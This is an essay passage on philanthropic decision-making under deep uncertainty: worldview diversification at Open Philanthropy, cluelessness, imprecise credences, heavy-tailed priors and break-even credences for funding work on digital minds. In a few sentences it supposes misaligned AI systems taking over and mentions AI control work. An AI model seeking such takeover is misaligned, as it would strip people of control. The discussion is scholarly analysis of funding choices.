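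One of Karnofsky's arguments for diversifying relies on diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good a guide to giving as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any of them does only twice as much good. Putting everything into the best one then achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while an equal split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. With these returns, the split is better only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. This argument therefore can't justify funding other causes if a far-future worldview is millions of times better by its own estimates.

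Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't require comparing worldviews. Before knowing which of them will be rich, people with different values might agree that anyone who ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on everybody's causes. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person would achieve half as much by her own standards as she could have, while the others would achieve far more by theirs. Karnofsky didn't think someone giving even $100,000 a year should diversify, since such a donor gives too little to run into diminishing returns. Under the Moral Marketplace Theory, by contrast, a donor of any size should split her money unless the representatives can find a better deal.

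In 2023 critics in the effective altruism movement argued that Open Philanthropy was giving animals too little. Using Rethink Priorities' moral weights, they calculated that the best animal campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities. Valuing human welfare a hundred times as highly as equal animal welfare would not have closed that gap. Yet animals had received an average of 17% of the money meant for near-term causes. The critics also pointed out that in several years Open Philanthropy had put most of its long-term funding into AI risk, another controversial cause.

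A senior member of staff replied that Open Philanthropy's own estimate of the gap was within a factor of ten, well within the margin of error. The organization had mostly set a separate standard for each area instead of comparing them directly, and was unsure whether to continue doing so. The critics' case is strong if the disagreement is mainly about how much chickens feel, because a funder can average over factual possibilities. It is weaker if the disagreement is about whether chickens' feelings matter as much as ours, because stating a factor of 1,000 in human units then requires assuming an exchange rate between moral theories.

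Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, directed more than $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. The organisation still divides its money among worldviews, generally according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that it will not maximise its impact by any single standard. It has no precise formula, so outsiders can't check whether the shares match its credences.

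None of the four worldviews is specifically about digital minds. *An update from Good Ventures* reports that in 2024 Open Philanthropy's staff were interested in funding research on whether such minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was not planning to pay for it. A theory's share of a real budget depends on what donors will support as well as on how much credence people give it. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, later announced that Good Ventures had become open to funding work on digital minds.

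## Acting when the probabilities have little evidence behind them

A funder that divides its money among worldviews by how credible it finds them has to put a number on each one's credibility. So does anyone who averages over moral theories, rescales them or bargains between them. But for several premises of the far-future arguments, the evidence doesn't determine a probability. The Digital Consciousness Model's results for language models depended heavily on a starting probability that the researchers had to choose. And nobody has a record of how often attempts to influence the next million years succeed or backfire.

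### Simple and complex cluelessness

We can't foresee most consequences of our actions, and these may matter more than the ones we can foresee. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that the problem is harmless in some cases and troubling in others.

If someone helps an old lady across the road, they may delay other people by a few seconds. If some of those people conceive children that day, even a short delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Different people will then be born, and one of them or their descendants might become a murderous dictator. Such effects don't fade with time and are unlikely to cancel out. If the act has a million later effects, each as large as the help itself and equally likely to be good or bad, their net effect will on average be about 800 times as large as the help, for better or worse.

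This is no reason not to help her. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does, so these effects don't change which option has the higher expected value. The philosopher James Lenman objected that this treats possibilities as equally likely merely because we can't tell which is more likely, a principle that can lead to contradictions. For example, someone who knows nothing about a book could put the probability that its cover is red at 1/2, because it is either red or not, or at 1/10, because there are ten colours. Greaves replies that only an unrestricted version of the principle leads to contradictions. The stories about the old lady match exactly, so it is safe to apply the principle to them.

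Donating to a malaria charity can save children, which affects the size of later populations. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, and these arguments aren't symmetrical. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*, which arises when we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one option to be much better, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

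### Using a set of probabilities

Someone facing complex cluelessness could settle on a single probability. Greaves explores the alternative of an *imprecise credence*, which is the set of all probabilities that the evidence leaves open. Each option then has a range of expected values. Under the *unanimity rule*, which philosophers usually call maximality, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set.

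Suppose a donor can spend $10,000 on malaria nets, which would save 2.5 lives, or on a project meant to protect a future with 10¹⁸ happy digital minds. She doesn't know whether the project would help or backfire.

| Change in the probability of a good future | Expected lives gained by the project | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| +10⁻¹² | 1,000,000 | Project |
| 0 | 0 | Nets |
| −10⁻¹² | −1,000,000 | Nets |

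If she gave the first row a probability of 0.6 and the last 0.4, the project would have an expected value of 200,000 lives and she should fund it. But if her set includes all three rows, neither option is better. They aren't equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to one would make it better, but here the nets could save 250 lives instead of 2.5 and the options would still be incomparable.

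When the doubt is about whether an act helps or harms, a larger future population only widens the range of values the act could have. With 10³⁰ minds at stake, the project's value would range from −10¹⁸ to 10¹⁸ lives. In the arguments about overpowering, by contrast, a large enough population could make up for almost any doubt.

Doubt about consciousness is less of an obstacle. Suppose we know that the project would raise the probability of the good future by 10⁻¹², and the probability that digital minds are conscious is between 0.001 and 0.9. The project is then worth between 1,000 and 900,000 lives, so it is better than the nets at every probability in that range.

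A donor who let the probability of consciousness be anything between 0 and 1 would lose this result. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that such wide credences can make learning from experience impossible. Suppose new evidence multiplies the odds that digital minds are conscious by a thousand. A credence of one in a billion rises to about one in a million, but a credence of one in a trillion rises to about one in a billion, and so on, so the set still extends down to zero. The donor therefore has to exclude some low probabilities, with little to guide her on where to set the lower limit.

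It is also unclear what the donor should do when her options are incomparable. Greaves considers saying that the donor may choose either, but a donkey between two equal bales of hay can also just pick one, and donors seem to face a deeper difficulty. A stricter rule would permit an option only if no alternative had a higher expected value on any probability in the set, and would forbid every option in the donor's case. Greaves tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible, which may explain donors' unease but doesn't help them choose.

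### Malaria nets and wishes

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that complex cluelessness undermines even ordinary advice about charity, such as Peter Singer's conclusion that people who want to do the most good should give to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish arranges treats for critically ill children at an average cost of $7,500, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500.

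Mogensen replies that saving a life is better than granting a wish only if all else is equal. Studies disagree about whether preventing child deaths makes populations grow or shrink, because parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population strains the environment but may produce more inventions. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, changing that risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point changes the expected number of future lives by 10,000. Granting the wish therefore has the higher expected value on some reasonable probabilities, so under the unanimity rule an impartial donor need not prefer the nets.

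The argument doesn't favour projects aimed at the far future. Mogensen points out that we have no good evidence that these projects achieve their ultimate aims, and that we are unlikely to get any, because nobody can observe results over such long periods. He doubts that the unanimity rule would require anyone to fund them.

He relies largely on intuition and can't prove that a reasonable person's credences must be spread widely enough to make the charities incomparable. The result may also depend on the unanimity rule when there are other ways to spend the money. Suppose the set contains two probabilities, and family planning does well exactly when malaria nets do badly.

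| | If population growth is good | If population growth is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | −10 |
| Family planning | −10 | 10 |
| Wishes | 1 | 1 |

The unanimity rule permits wishes because neither alternative is better than wishes in both columns. But wishes are never the best option, so a rule that permits an option only if it is best under at least one of the probabilities would rule them out.

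Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he has no decision theory that supports them, gives the long term due weight and doesn't understate our uncertainty. Someone could reasonably doubt the unanimity rule more than they doubt that distributing nets does more good than granting wishes. Such confidence is harder to justify for a project to benefit digital minds in a million years, since few people have firm intuitions about it.

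### Consequences nobody has thought of

The arguments about population are familiar, but DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers consequences that people haven't thought of or can describe only vaguely. For instance, "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which the AI leaves nothing for humans and futures in which it gives them 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni proposes filling in the details in many ways, calculating an option's expected value for each, and applying the unanimity rule to the results.

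One of his examples is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. The campaign might prevent atrocities against them and encourage humans and AIs to cooperate. But public sympathy might make it easier for misaligned AIs to take over. How these effects compare depends on how easily people can tell which systems are sentient, how the public would otherwise treat AIs, and whether misaligned AIs would reward good treatment. Even someone who knew all three would find it hard to say whether the campaign would do more good than harm.

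DiGiovanni reaches the same conclusion about AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned, but could also make companies complacent. He guesses that such work might change the probability of a lasting AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He admits that he pulled the figures "out of thin air", but says this illustrates his point that nothing justifies a narrower range.

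Greaves and MacAskill had already considered a version of this worry, that we may be missing important possibilities. In the Middle Ages, people who wanted to help the distant future might have spread Christianity by force, without suspecting how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill answer that someone can include "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" as one more possibility and still act rationally on her current estimates. DiGiovanni objects that we have no idea what value to give it. People tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the known ones may be a biased sample. We also can't assume that the unknown ones cancel out. Learning that a welfare campaign might help misaligned AIs should change what we expect of the possibilities we haven't discovered, but nobody knows by how much.

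In a later essay, *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) concludes that concern for everyone's good, however distant, never justifies preferring one action to another, though honesty and compassion can still guide us. He adds that people who reject the argument should look at where they think it fails. If we may set aside consequences we are clueless about, near-term causes probably deserve priority. If we must form a best guess about everything, we should consider much stranger possibilities than donors usually do.

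One objection is that the argument would also make everyday choices impossible. Greaves observes that people face conflicting reasons when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most of them manage. DiGiovanni replies that in familiar matters we understand the causes and have a record of success. This reply is convincing for treating a headache, but many choices, such as how to prevent a nuclear war, are less familiar than that and more familiar than influencing the fate of the universe. It is unclear at what point our judgment stops being good enough.

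### Shrinking speculative estimates

Holden Karnofsky has a different reason for distrusting speculative estimates, which needs only ordinary probabilities. He argues that a rough calculation is one piece of evidence, and that a donor should combine it with her *prior*, which is what she believed about such projects before seeing the calculation. If her prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the prior has a mean of zero, the combined estimate is

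E = X × s² / (s² + e²)

Here X is the original estimate, s is the standard deviation of the prior, and e is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose s is 1, and a speculative calculation gives an X of 1,000 with an e of 1,000. The combined estimate is 1,000 × 1/(1 + 1,000,000), or about 0.001. If X and e are both a million, the combined estimate is about a millionth. So if e grows in proportion to X, larger claims count for less, as they should with Pascal's mugger.

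This depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the true value exceeds 1,000 is less than 10^(−200,000). A *heavy-tailed* prior still makes extreme values unlikely, but far less so. The probability is about one in a billion under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and about one in 3,000 under a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails. The table compares the three priors, with both heavy-tailed ones centred on zero with a scale of 1.

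| Original estimate | Normal prior | Student-t prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, error 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000, error 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.95 |
| 1,000, error 100 | 0.1 | 960 | 980 |

In the first two rows, a true value near zero is only one standard error from the estimate, so error easily explains the high figure. In the last row it is ten standard errors away, and on a heavy-tailed prior it is much more likely that the project is extraordinarily good than that the calculation went extraordinarily wrong. Karnofsky's caution is therefore right for very rough estimates on most priors, but for more precise estimates the choice of prior can change the result by a factor of ten thousand.

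Some evidence for heavy tails comes from other fields. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) reports an argument that, in experiments comparing two versions of a product, a Student-t prior fits the true effects better than a normal one because a few changes have unusually large effects. Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, applies the method to charities and traces many disagreements about causes to different views of how much evidence a project needs. But nobody has measured the effects of a sample of far-future projects, so we have no data for building a prior for them.

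A donor who can't choose a prior has to use a set of probabilities again. If her set includes the normal and Cauchy priors, the last row gives a range from 0.1 to 980, which is incomparable with a sure benefit of 10. Shrinking a positive estimate towards zero never makes it negative, so it doesn't address the worry that a project will backfire.

### In defence of precise credences

Some philosophers think rationality requires a single credence however poor the evidence is. Mogensen describes Adam Elga's argument for this view. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays her $15 if it stays dry and costs her $10 if it rains. A second bet pays her $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it stays dry. The first has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10, so the unanimity rule lets her decline both, even though accepting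 both would guarantee her $5. Anyone with a single credence would accept at least one of them.

She could avoid the loss by judging the two bets together, since accepting both is better than declining both under every probability in her set. But then she must accept that two choices can each be rational on their own but irrational together. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends imprecision against the demand for a precise best guess.

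In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) offers a way to keep a single number for each credence by treating complex cluelessness as fragility. A credence is fragile if it would change a lot with more evidence or thought. Someone might give a probability of 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to a digital mind being conscious, but only the second is fragile. This account describes the donor's position well and lets her maximise expected value, but she may then send all her money to a project because of a credence of 0.51 that could easily have been 0.49.

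A single number can also count against far-future projects. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers someone who knows so little about the distant future that she thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad, by equal amounts. The distant future then has an expected value of zero, and preventing extinction matters only for the people who would otherwise die. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, that work saves 80,000 lives in expectation, while malaria nets would save 250,000 for the same money.

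Greaves and MacAskill don't say whether credences should be precise, but they doubt that any plausible imprecision undermines their case. AI safety work would save only 0.001 lives per $100 if there were just 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and spending $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. They think no reasonable set of probabilities includes this combination, but they are more confident that it would be unreasonable as a single best guess.

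Their reply works against people who think the benefits might be small. DiGiovanni objects instead that the work might do harm, which would make the figure negative, and showing that AI safety is probably not a waste of money doesn't answer that. They do say it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is plausible for research with a direct aim, but much less so for attempts to influence the future through a long chain of causes. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) similarly hold that the usual argument supports only a few projects aimed at risks from technology, and that broader claims are more speculative. They are unsure, for example, whether faster economic growth makes extinction more or less likely.

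The unanimity rule may also give outliers too much power. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that no sharp line separates reasonable from unreasonable probabilities. If so, the most extreme probability in the set is the one whose inclusion is most arbitrary, yet it can by itself prevent any comparison. Giving it less influence seems sensible, but the donor would then have to decide how much less, which requires some of the precision she wanted to avoid.

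### Break-even credences

Whichever side is right, a donor can work out which of her doubts could change her decision. Suppose giving $10,000 to a project raises the chance of a good future by 10⁻¹⁰, and there is a 0.5 chance that this future contains 10¹⁸ digital minds. Suppose also that there is a 0.2 chance that these minds are conscious, and that each has a life as good as a happy human's. The project's expected value is then 10 million lives, compared with 2.5 for nets.

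This result looks very secure when only one figure changes at a time. If any one of the effect on the future, the chance that people build the minds, the chance that the minds are conscious, or the value of their lives is a hundred times lower, the project is still worth 100,000 lives. If all four are a hundred times lower, it is worth 0.1 lives and the nets are better. That combination would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but they may not be, because someone who is too optimistic about one figure is probably too optimistic about others. The analysis therefore has to vary the figures together.

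It should also report *break-even credences*, the values at which the two options are equally good. The table gives the break-even credence for digital minds being conscious, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Digital minds in a good future | If the donation raises its chance by 10⁻¹⁰ | If by 10⁻¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 0.5 | None is enough |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.0005 | None is enough |
| 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 |
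| 10³⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Someone who puts the chance of consciousness at 1% should make the same choice as someone who puts it at 90% if there are 10¹⁸ minds and the effect is the larger one, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before choosing. Their choices should differ from each other if there are 10¹¹ minds.

Break-even credences are very different when the doubt is about whether the outcome would be good or bad. If the minds' lives will be either as good as a happy human's or equally bad, the project with 10¹⁸ minds is better than nets only when the probability of good lives is above about 50.00001%. The same threshold applies to the probability that the project helps, if it would otherwise do equal harm. A donor who can only narrow either probability to between 40% and 60% therefore can't conclude which option is better.

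### Finding out more before acting

The donor could pay for research first. Suppose her credence that the earlier project gains a million lives, rather than losing a million, ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. A study of whether the project helps or harms has a 70% chance of being right in either case. The table gives the expected number of lives saved, leaving out the cost of the study.

| Credence that the project helps | Best choice now | Lives saved by acting now | Lives saved by studying first |
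|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Nets | 2.5 | About 100,000 |
| 0.5 | Nets | 2.5 | About 200,000 |
| 0.6 | Project | 200,000 | About 300,000 |

The study is worth doing at every credence in her range, although the project is worth doing at only some of them. The study would also let her decide about the project under the unanimity rule, because a favourable result would move her range to between 0.61 and 0.78, and an unfavourable one to between 0.22 and 0.39.

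Research doesn't always help this much. If her credence started anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, a favourable result would leave it anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.95. A study that was right only 55% of the time wouldn't settle the question even for the narrower range. *Axiological Cluelessness* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' five-year political forecasts were little better than chance, so a study of effects a million years from now is unlikely to be right 70% of the time. Narrower questions, such as how people react to a campaign for digital minds, are more promising.

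Greaves and MacAskill count research among the best ways to help the far future, along with investing money until better opportunities appear. They calculate that even a 90% chance that a later government misuses such a fund within a century amounts to a risk of only about 2% a year, which investment returns could plausibly exceed. But some decisions can't be delayed that long. If companies build digital minds at scale in the next few decades, a study that takes fifty years will come too late to affect how they do it.

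Research can also do harm. Learning what makes a machine conscious could help people protect such machines, or help someone build billions of them to do unpleasant work. DiGiovanni's argument applies to research too, so a donor who accepts it has no impartial reason to prefer the study to the nets.
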